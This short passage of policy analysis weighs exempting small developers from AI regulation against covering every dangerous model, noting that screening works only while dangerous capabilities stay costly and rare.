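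The hardest conflict is between sparing small developers and covering every dangerous model. Screening eases this conflict while dangerous abilities are expensive and few developers have them. If Ball is right about how fast costs fall, thousands of developers could eventually have such abilities, and legislators would have to choose between burdening small firms and leaving some dangerous models uncovered.
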